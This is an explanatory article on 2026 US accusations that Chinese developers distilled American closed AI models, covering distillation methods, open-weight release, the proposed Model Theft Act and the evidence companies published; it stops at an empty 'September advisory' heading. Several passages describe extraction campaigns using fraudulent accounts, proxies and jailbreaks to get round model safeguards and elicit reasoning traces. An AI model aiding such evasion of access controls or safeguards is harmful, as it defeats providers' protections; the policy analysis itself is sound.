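# Distillation accusations against China and the 2026 US debate over restricting open-weight AI models

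## Background: distillation, open-weight models and why the two became linked

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used it for more than a decade, often to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. In 2026 the US government and several American AI companies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, on a large scale and through disguised accounts.

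Most of the accused companies release their own models as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed* model stays on its owner's computers, and customers can use it only through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid service that lets software send queries to the model. By July, the accusation that Chinese companies had copied closed models had become one of the main arguments in Washington for restricting Chinese open-weight models. Whether the accusation supports restrictions depends partly on what a student model takes from its teacher.

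### How distillation works

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. Software generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the end and repeating. A student model can therefore learn from the teacher model's probabilities or, if those aren't available, from the text the teacher generates.

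The original method used the probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators and wanted to compress large image and speech classifiers into models cheap enough to serve many users. They noticed that a classifier's wrong answers carry information. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between them reveals how the classifier generalizes. The bare label "BMW" reveals nothing of the kind. But such small numbers hardly affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened them with a "temperature", T:

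qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i and qᵢ is the resulting probability. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are roughly 67%, 24% and 9%, so a student trained to match these "soft targets" at the same temperature can also learn how the teacher scores the less likely classes.

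On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After one correction for its bias against the missing digit, the smaller network recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits.

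Most frontier models do not expose their raw scores, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so customers of closed models usually have to rely on "black-box" distillation, which uses only the text a model produces. In the derivation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher's spread of probabilities is then reduced to the one token that appeared, and matching the teacher becomes ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on example texts. Each example gives the student model less information than the full probabilities would, which is one reason a developer using this method wants a great many examples.

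The developer first chooses prompts, usually in an area where the student is weak. A script sends them to the teacher's API and stores the replies. The developer filters out replies that are wrong, garbled or repetitive, and trains the student on the rest.

For example, a prompt might ask, "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The teacher replies, "From 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours, and 25 minutes remain, so 2 hours 25 minutes." A program confirms the answer by subtracting the times, then saves the prompt and reply as one training item. During training, the student receives the prompt and assigns a probability to each successive token of the teacher's reply. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the student gives the token "25" a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 1.20. Once small adjustments to the student's weights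 have raised the probability to 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. In the standard formulation, which *SODA* (2026) sets out, only the reply counts towards the penalty, so the student learns to imitate the teacher's replies rather than the user's prompts.

A reply that includes its working is better training material than a bare answer. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that train the student model on whole *reasoning traces*, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

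Published Chinese research uses the same method. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers later added a stage that refined and scored the teacher model's responses before training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

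Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot copy a model wholesale. A thief would need the model's weights to do that, and the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, also gave examples nobody objects to: Google distills its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics routinely distill commercial models for research. The American companies object to rivals training competing products on their models' outputs, which violates their terms of service.

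### Open-weight and closed models

Companies with closed models sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, charge subscriptions for their apps and a fee per token for their APIs. Because only they hold the weights, no other company can offer the same models for less without a deal with them. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cited spending data from the payments company Ramp that put Anthropic's market share among businesses at 43.5% in July and OpenAI's at 39.7%.

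A company that publishes its weights gives up that exclusivity, because anyone with enough hardware can host the model if the licence allows it. The publisher then needs other ways to make money. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, sells API access to the versions it hosts itself. That business had a gross margin of 82.9%, Nolan reported, but the company as a whole took in only 475 million yuan (about $71 million) in the first seven months of 2026 and lost 715 million yuan. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from services built on Kimi K3. Chip companies have another reason to publish weights, since a model tuned to run well on their hardware helps them sell it.

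The price gap can be wide. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for the Chinese open-weight GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 on one test of web-page design, but that is a favourable case for the open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows Fable 5 with a clear lead on expert professional work over even the stronger Kimi K3.

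An "open-weight" release discloses less than an "open-source" one. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Someone who downloads such a model can run and modify it, but cannot rebuild it or tell from the release which teacher model's answers were used to train it.

The two kinds of model also differ in how much control their owners keep after release. Anthropic can close an account, change Claude's safeguards or withdraw a model. Moonshot can delete Kimi K3 from its own page, but copies that companies have already downloaded to their own servers keep working. Third parties also re-host and modify the files. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced copies modified to remove refusals and found that 57% descended from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones, and that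 the same re-publishers handled both. A government can forbid companies to use a published model, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

### Why Chinese companies lead in open models

Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads only in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 mainline open language models. The French company Mistral had dominated downloads after ChatGPT appeared, followed by Meta's Llama models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American ones. They were also the base for 70% of new derivatives, the adapted versions that other developers publish.

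Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads, while Moonshot and MiniMax, better known for very large models, had a small fraction of that.

Download counts need some care. Automated systems fetch the same small model again and again, and a large company's deployment may register as a single download. Lambert and Brand found the same trend in other measures, though, and later figures point the same way:

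- On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 by mid-August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's own figure of 3 billion includes other platforms. Neither number is comparable with Lambert and Brand's, who filtered out suspicious spikes in their historical data and counted fewer models.
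- On OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many different models, six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, and the three American ones 19 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* cautions that this leaves out companies' own APIs and apps, where much of the closed models' business lies.
- In research papers that used a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, by the count in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

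Part of the explanation is that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024 on the public benchmarks that Lambert and Brand followed. Chinese companies also released models often and in a wide range of sizes. In July 2025 alone, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba released at least seven strong models, ranging from 30 billion to a trillion parameters. Willison (2025), a software developer who logs such releases, concluded that the best open models now came from China. Meta lost its following after Llama 4, and the leading American companies had little reason to give their best models away because they had paying customers for closed ones.

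Chinese companies had more to gain from publishing. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's releases as a strategy to make Qwen a component that others build on. Publishing is also linked to American policy, the subject of *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, but a company short of chips can still reach foreign users if those users run the weights on their own machines.

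American businesses are among those users. Thomson Reuters built an in-house model for reviewing documents on top of Qwen, and the legal software company Harvey built one on Kimi K3. American companies also release open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, and some have had exceptionally many downloads for their size.

### How the complaint reached open models

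DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic named in February, all publish their models' weights. If they had sold access only through APIs, the dispute would have been an ordinary one between competitors over broken terms of service. But with the weights published, whatever a model gained from the American models' answers is in a file that anyone can run, and closing the accounts used to collect those answers can't undo that. So people who first objected to how a model was made came to object to its release.

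The dispute escalated when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and performs close to the best closed models. The investor Tunguz dates the release to July 16, and within a week senior officials were talking about theft and sanctions. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes two camps in Washington. One wants Chinese models restricted or banned from American infrastructure and cites theft as one reason among several; the other relies on those models and denies that anything improper happened.

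But openness concerns how a developer distributes a model, while distillation is a way of training one. A company can publish the weights of a model it trained on data it gathered itself or on the outputs of its own larger model. Another can secretly collect answers from a rival's model, train on them, and sell the result only through an API, where outsiders would have a harder time examining it. A rule against open weights would restrict the first company but not the second.

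### Main events, February to November 2026

- February: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish accounts of attempts by Chinese companies to distill their models.
- April 22: The Senate Judiciary Committee holds a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation.
- April 23: The White House science office issues NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" (the April memo).
- July: US Commerce Department officials raise distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu.
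- July 16: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.
- July 21: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions on Chinese labs that built models on "theft".
- July 22: White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.
- July 24: Technology companies publish "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" (the open letter).
- September 8: The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI name six Chinese companies (the September advisory).
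- November 16: Washington announces further limits on China's access to advanced chips.
- November 18–19: Shenzhen hosts the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, with a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned.

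## Where the line between ordinary distillation and extraction is drawn

Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to distillation itself. The Trump administration, the sponsors of the main bill in Congress and the signers of the open letter all describe it as a normal part of AI development. Anthropic has made the most detailed complaint, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

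Participants in the debate disagree about whether what makes some distillation wrong is the scale of the collection, deception in gaining access, breach of contract, or the developer's nationality. The answer matters a great deal to other developers who train on another company's outputs, but hardly matters in Anthropic's own case, because Anthropic alleged all four.

### What the memo, the companies and the letter treat as decisive

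The April memo distinguishes extraction from ordinary distillation mainly by scale and deception. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who signed it, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models (quoted in Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). He objected to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), he meant foreign entities, mostly in China, that disguise themselves with coordinated proxy accounts and use jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

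Kratsios repeated the distinction after Kimi K3 came out, this time condemning "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) inferred two categories from the administration's statements. Small-scale or authorized distillation counts as normal, and industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts, evasive access or broken terms counts as theft. The two descriptions would differ on a company that broke the terms by sending ten million queries from an account in its own name, without any disguise. Axios' summary would cover this because it includes broken terms, but Kratsios's wording would not because nothing about it is covert.

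"Industrial-scale" has no agreed threshold either. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and called all three industrial-scale. Sokhansanj suggested that DeepSeek's activity might be closer to what every AI company does. The vagueness does little harm in the memo, which commits the government to sharing information, helping companies coordinate, developing better defences and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it would matter more in a law with penalties.

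For the American companies, the line depends on whether the model's owner gave permission. Anthropic's complaint is based on both its terms of service and its regional access restrictions, and Toner called the breach of terms "a contractual violation". *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, likewise distinguishes adversarial distillation from distillation that a developer has authorized. On this view, the same ten million queries are acceptable if the owner has agreed to them.

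*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft, draws the line at illegality. It defends distillation as a "widely used technique" and contrasts it with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which it wants "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address. It is unclear whether "unlawful" covers a plain breach of contract. If it does, the signers and Anthropic agree. If it doesn't, the letter does not condemn a developer who ignores a company's terms but tells no lies. This ambiguity may have made the letter easier to sign for OpenAI and Google, which both forbid rivals to train on their outputs.

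### The Model Theft Act, clause by clause

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar proposed a more precise test on April 15 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted one amendment by voice vote and approved the bill 43 to 0, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

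The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) gives the Commerce Department the lead role that the original bill gave the State Department. Its only change to the definitions is that the Commerce secretary, instead of the secretary of state, would designate additional "countries of concern". The definition of an extraction attack was still the same in June, when Huizenga offered the text as an addition to a larger bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

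The bill protects a *closed-source AI model*, which it defines in the ordinary sense: the weights are private, the owner sets the terms, and access is only through an interface the owner controls. A model still meets the definition if the owner authorizes someone else to host or modify it.

The model does not have to be powerful. A shop's customer-service bot with private weights qualifies, just as Claude does. But the owner must be a "United States person", so a closed model from Mistral would get no protection. The owner needs only a contractual right to control access, so Congress does not have to decide whether anyone owns a model's outputs.

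A *model extraction attack* starts with the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

- The querying gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

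The conditions are alternatives, so a developer who breaks such terms can meet the definition without lying about its identity or evading a block. The bill sets no minimum number of queries. It also doesn't require the new model to compete with the old one, although if a company's terms forbid only competing uses, the breach-of-terms condition is narrower for that company's model.

The bill does not define "capabilities," and its opening findings make the word harder to interpret. They give model weights and architectures as examples of what attackers acquire, but black-box distillation yields neither. A developer who asks a model how long a train journey takes gets a few lines of worked arithmetic, and it is unclear how many such answers make up a capability.

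The definition also depends on purpose, which an outsider can rarely observe directly. The bill therefore lets officials infer purpose from "the totality of circumstances", including the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a correlation with another model's development timeline. Scale can thus count as evidence of purpose, although it is not part of the definition.

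These signs can mislead. Suppose two European companies each send 200,000 programming questions to Claude from 50 accounts in the month before they release a coding model. One trains on the answers, while the other only compares them with its own model's answers. The logs could look identical. If the second company used its real name and Anthropic's terms allowed the comparison, the definition would not cover it, because purpose alone is not enough. But if it had opened some accounts under other names to get past a usage limit, it would satisfy the credentials condition, and officials might infer the required purpose. The definition sets no standard of proof for that inference. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports legislation on the subject, has warned that careless drafting could criminalize standard academic benchmarking.

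The bill excludes from its definition of an attack any training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorization. Its findings call such training "a legitimate research method". Each company therefore decides which training is legitimate for its own model. Anthropic could let a university distill Claude for safety research and refuse a rival, and the bill would uphold both choices. Anthropic could also change what counts as an attack under federal law by editing its terms.

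The definition of an attack doesn't mention nationality. That enters through *entity of concern*, the category of people and companies that the government would have to investigate and could then sanction. It covers any foreign person or entity that

- is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or has its ultimate parent company there;
- operates under the direction or control of such an entity; or
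- is conducting or attempting a model extraction attack on an American closed model.

The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia. The Commerce secretary could add others from a list of countries under US arms embargoes. But the last item in the definition of an entity of concern applies to foreign companies wherever they are based, so a company in Paris or Toronto would become an entity of concern by attacking a model.

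### Hard cases

An American start-up that trained a coding model on Claude's answers, using its own paid account and in breach of Anthropic's terms, would be carrying out a model extraction attack as the House bill defines it. But only foreign persons and entities can be entities of concern, so the start-up would face a legal dispute with Anthropic rather than action by the Commerce Department. Kratsios's memo doesn't cover the start-up either, because it is about foreign campaigns. Elon Musk described similar conduct in his case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He testified that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", Sokhansanj reports.

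A European lab that did the same thing, however, would be an entity of concern, because it is foreign and is conducting an attack. The official title of Huizenga and Moolenaar's bill refers to "foreign adversaries", yet a French company could be put on a public list of attackers for a breach that would get a Californian company's account closed. A European lab is an entity of concern only while it "is conducting or attempting" an attack, so it might escape the label by stopping before the government finishes its assessment, whereas a Chinese lab that stopped would keep the label because it is based in China.

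In the reverse case, a Chinese lab pays openly under its own name and deceives no one. Whether the bill treats this as an attack depends largely on the seller's terms. If the seller has expressly allowed the lab to train on the answers, the exclusion applies and there is no attack, even though the lab is an entity of concern. No version of the bill forbids a Chinese company to learn from an American model with the owner's consent. If the seller accepts Chinese customers but prohibits training, the lab meets the breach-of-terms condition, so the bill would cover conduct that a rule against covert campaigns would not. If the seller bars customers in China, as Anthropic's regional restrictions suggest it does, the lab would first have to find a way in, perhaps through an intermediary, and would probably meet the condition about geographic restrictions.

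Training on answers found on the public web is probably outside the definition. People post chatbot answers in forums, code repositories and data sets, so a developer who collects web pages will gather some of them whether it means to or not. All three conditions apply to "such querying", and this developer has sent the closed model no queries. It may never have accepted the model's terms. Publishing the answers first would not protect a developer who had paid someone to collect and post them, because the bill's public list would include those who "directed" an attack as well as those who carried it out.

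Distilling an open-weight American model, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Google's Gemma, is not an attack under the bill, whoever does it, because a model with published weights isn't closed-source. A Chinese developer can download GPT-OSS and read the full probabilities for every token, which is the richer training signal that Hinton and his co-authors used. The developer would have to respect the licence but would not violate the Model Theft Act. The bill does treat collecting only a model's text output as an attack if the owner has forbidden it, even though text is less informative than the full probabilities.

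Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western lab can legally learn from a Chinese open model but may not make equivalent use of GPT or Claude outputs. If the Chinese model did learn from Claude, an American start-up that trains on it indirectly gains capabilities from Claude that Anthropic would refuse to sell it for that purpose. The definition of an attack doesn't cover the start-up, because it has queried only an open model.

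### What existing law covers

Some existing law would already apply if Congress legislated on distillation, but lawyers disagree about how much it covers. The trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler told *The New York Times* that it was not clear whether this kind of distillation is illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

Contract law gives the companies their clearest claim. If a customer accepts terms that forbid training a competing model and then trains one, the company can close the account and sue for breach. But contract is a weak deterrent against the conduct the memo describes. It binds only those who accept it, so it does not help against a developer who gets the model's answers elsewhere. A company may also struggle to identify a customer using a false name, bring it to court and prove how much money the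 breach cost.

Trade secret law, if it applies, offers stronger remedies, including criminal ones. It protects valuable information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A model's weights clearly fit that description, but a distiller doesn't obtain them. Sokhansanj argues that a model's answers are not secret, because anyone with an account can get them. By that reasoning, the distiller has studied a product sold to the public.

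Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes one of two replies, a theory that the secret is the whole set of "learned representations" inside the model, which the owner spent billions to develop and chose to expose only through controlled access. On this theory, distillation differs from taking apart a purchased product because the distiller reconstructs something the seller deliberately kept, rather than examining something the seller handed over. But every customer gets some evidence of what a model has learned, so the theory needs to specify when collecting many permitted outputs becomes theft.

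The other reply is that the collection may be so large, or so devious, that no ordinary customer could have managed it. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a claim go ahead against a defendant accused of scraping enough life insurance quotes to threaten the plaintiff's business, even though anyone could look up the quotes one at a time. Sokhansanj doubts that the case helps AI companies, since it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. A model does not store its answers in a table that someone could copy. Sokhansanj thought the companies' claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained full non-public reasoning traces or token probabilities, but in July saw no evidence that they had.

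The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, penalizes accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what the authorization allows, so whether it applies depends on how the developer gained access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorized access merely by misusing information they are allowed to see. A developer who uses a valid account and trains on the model's answers is therefore unlikely to have violated the act, even if the provider's terms prohibit such training.

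A developer that uses false accounts is in a different legal position, especially after a company has cut it off. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had typed other people's credentials into a public state website to extract records that were not open to the public. A developer that uses someone else's credentials, or keeps returning under new names after each ban, looks more like those defendants than like Van Buren. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising legal route, but it depends on proving who was behind the accounts.

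Copyright is the least likely to help. An AI system cannot be an author under US law, and its output is protected only if a human contributed enough of it. A distiller also doesn't copy the software that runs the model. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the student may even have an entirely different architecture from the teacher. The remaining argument is that a company owns its training data as a creative compilation. *License to Distill*, an analysis on the website of the investment firm Variant, finds this weak too, because gathering nearly everything on the internet involves little creative selection, the model's answers don't reveal what selection there was, and most of the texts belong to other people. Patents are no more promising, and Sokhansanj notes that the leading companies haven't even claimed infringement.

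A company with a valid copyright would still face the defence of fair use, which US law allows for some "transformative" copying. The federal government strengthened that defence on September 1, when the Justice Department told the court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. The following week, US security agencies issued the September advisory against Chinese distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that these two positions are inconsistent.

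Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called distillation "IP theft" in July, and Klaassen's charge of inconsistency is fair against that phrase. If training on a journalist's article doesn't infringe the journalist's rights, it is hard to see why training on Claude's answer, which has no human author, should infringe Anthropic's. But the government can consistently regard training on text as fair use and still object to a company that used false accounts to get the text.

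The Model Theft Act's conditions about evaded controls and false credentials overlap with conduct that prosecutors might already pursue under the computer fraud law. Its breach-of-terms condition goes further, since it could make a private contract dispute grounds for federal sanctions.

### Whether breach of terms should be enough

Even some supporters of the bill dislike that step. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a Center for Data Innovation article, Maldonado wants Congress to pass the bill with a narrower definition. Maldonado argues that terms of service are private contracts that differ from one company to the next, change often and forbid much that poses no security risk. Maldonado's definition would require both intentional account fraud and systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. Maldonado would also add explicit protection for academic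 research, security testing and open-source development.

Several of the hard cases would change if the definition required all of its criteria to be met instead of any one of them. The European lab that broke the terms under its own name would no longer count as an attacker, nor would the Chinese lab that paid openly. A benchmarking company with a few false accounts would count as one only if it also extracted capabilities systematically. The campaigns that Anthropic alleges, with thousands of fraudulent accounts and millions of exchanges, would still qualify if the government could prove them.

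The objection is weaker in one respect, because the breach-of-terms condition covers only terms that specifically prohibit using a model's outputs to train or improve another model. Breaking a rule about spam or medical advice does not meet it. But companies can still rewrite their terms, including those about training. The closest thing to a check on this is that a company that forbids too much may lose customers.

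The case for keeping violation of the provider's terms as a condition is that extraction and ordinary use consist of the same act, sending a prompt and receiving an answer. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines the difference as the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. Without those terms, little would separate a distiller from any other heavy user. Maldonado's own test also relies partly on them, since an account opened from Shanghai through an intermediary is improper largely because the provider's rules exclude customers there.

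A definition of extraction that requires fraud would also be easy to plan around. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore could open a genuine account in its own name with a provider that accepts it, ignore the ban on training, and collect ten million answers without lying to anyone. The provider would lose as much, and the developer would gain as much, as if the answers had come through a network of false accounts. If the harm lies in what the rival model learns, it makes little sense for the definition to depend on the name on the account.

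Defenders can add that the president would not have to sanction every company that met the definition. *Just Security* counts this discretion among the bill's strengths because it leaves room to bargain with the companies. It is less reassuring for a European lab, because the bill requires the government to publish the names of the attackers it identifies, whether or not it sanctions them. Maldonado expects those findings to rest largely on what AI companies report about their own competitors, and asks for a public summary of the evidence behind each name.

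The strangest results come from the combination of two provisions. A breach of terms is enough to count as an attack, and an attack is enough to make any foreign company an entity of concern. Congress could limit the breach-of-terms condition to companies based in, or controlled from, countries of concern. That would exclude the European lab but still cover the Singapore subsidiary. However, whether a broken contract became a matter for the US government would then depend more on who owned the company than on what it did. Maldonado's version avoids that problem, but it exempts any company that is honest about its identity.

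## Who accused whom, and on what evidence

Most of the public evidence of covert distillation comes from the American companies that own the models and from US government agencies. The companies have published summaries of their logs rather than the logs themselves. They claim that Chinese developers collected American models' outputs for training, that the developers disguised the collection, and that the Chinese government knew. The public evidence is strong for the first claim, fairly good for the second in several cases, and weak for the third.

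### From R1 to the February disclosures

The dispute began with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data improperly, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Fortune* that OpenAI would struggle to prove this without DeepSeek's internal data. OpenAI could see the queries that reached its servers, but not what a customer did with the replies.

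Some accusers cited the behaviour of DeepSeek's models as evidence. V3, the model underneath R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT, and Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the House Select Committee on China that this reflected the scale of the distillation. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on enough ChatGPT conversations from public web pages could make the same mistake. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation, saying that V3's data came from crawling the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). That denial does not cover R1 or the use of data generated by other companies' models.

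Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, also estimated that DeepSeek probably needed only a few accounts and a few thousand samples for R1. Later accusations involved far larger numbers.

In a memo to the same House committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI reported that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that masked where the requests came from. It also reported that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and it described networks of unauthorized resellers. Bloomberg's account of the memo, in the Taipei Times (2026), gives no number of accounts or queries. In a passage that Mahmood quotes, OpenAI said it had seen similar activity from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories, which it did not name. It also linked some distillation to Russia.

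Activity on an employee's account does not prove that the employer ordered it, although code for bulk collection is hard to explain as private curiosity. OpenAI's phrase "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees", which The News quotes from a Reuters report, also does not show how OpenAI linked the accounts to those employees.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The group's analysts inferred from the range of questions that the senders wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. They said Google's systems had recognized the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

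In this report, Google attributed the extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and named no company or country behind them. It was willing to name China elsewhere in the report, where it ties hacking and phishing to specific Chinese groups. Mahmood cites the report as an accusation against Chinese companies, and others in the debate have read it the same way.

Anthropic's February 23 post was much more specific. In it, the company named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

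Anthropic cited different evidence for each company. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that some of their traffic was synchronized across accounts that shared payment methods. For Moonshot, it said metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it said it had compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans, and had seen nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That switch is the weakest evidence of these, since any heavy user might move to a better model at once.

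The post includes one approximate prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and would be harmless on its own. Anthropic argued that variations on it had arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Outsiders cannot verify that pattern from the post, because it does not include the logs, the account records or the dates of each campaign.

Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts may therefore include many that a Chinese lab shared with a reseller's other customers.

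### The April memo and the State Department cable

On April 23, Kratsios's memo made covert distillation an official US accusation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the memo "found" foreign entities engaged in industrial-scale campaigns. Defense One (2026) observed that the memo named no offenders. In a post on X, Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands of proxies". He may have been repeating Anthropic's figure of 24,000 accounts, which would fit that phrase. He may also have had intelligence that he could not publish.

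The memo described the offenders as "principally based in China", as quoted in O'Brien (2026), *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* called them "China-backed actors". That is a different accusation, because a private company can be based in China without any official supporting what it does.

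According to Digital Policy Alert, Kratsios also said that the resulting models perform comparably to the originals on select benchmarks at lower cost but do not fully replicate them, and that distillation campaigns can be used to remove safeguards. A day later, the State Department went further in a cable to its diplomatic posts, saying that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models, according to a Dawn report that cited a copy seen by Reuters.

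Anthropic had made a milder claim in February, that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards. A model can lose them without the developer intending it. If a student model is trained on a million programming answers, its training data contains few refusals of dangerous requests, so it has little chance to learn when to refuse. To show that a developer stripped the safeguards on purpose, the State Department would need evidence of how the developer selected or edited its data.

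The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies in Anthropic's post. It instructed diplomats to raise the matter with foreign counterparts, warn them about using distilled models and prepare for later action. The department sent a separate demarche, a formal complaint, for delivery in Beijing.

In late June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of carrying out the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot over Kimi K3.

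### The September advisory

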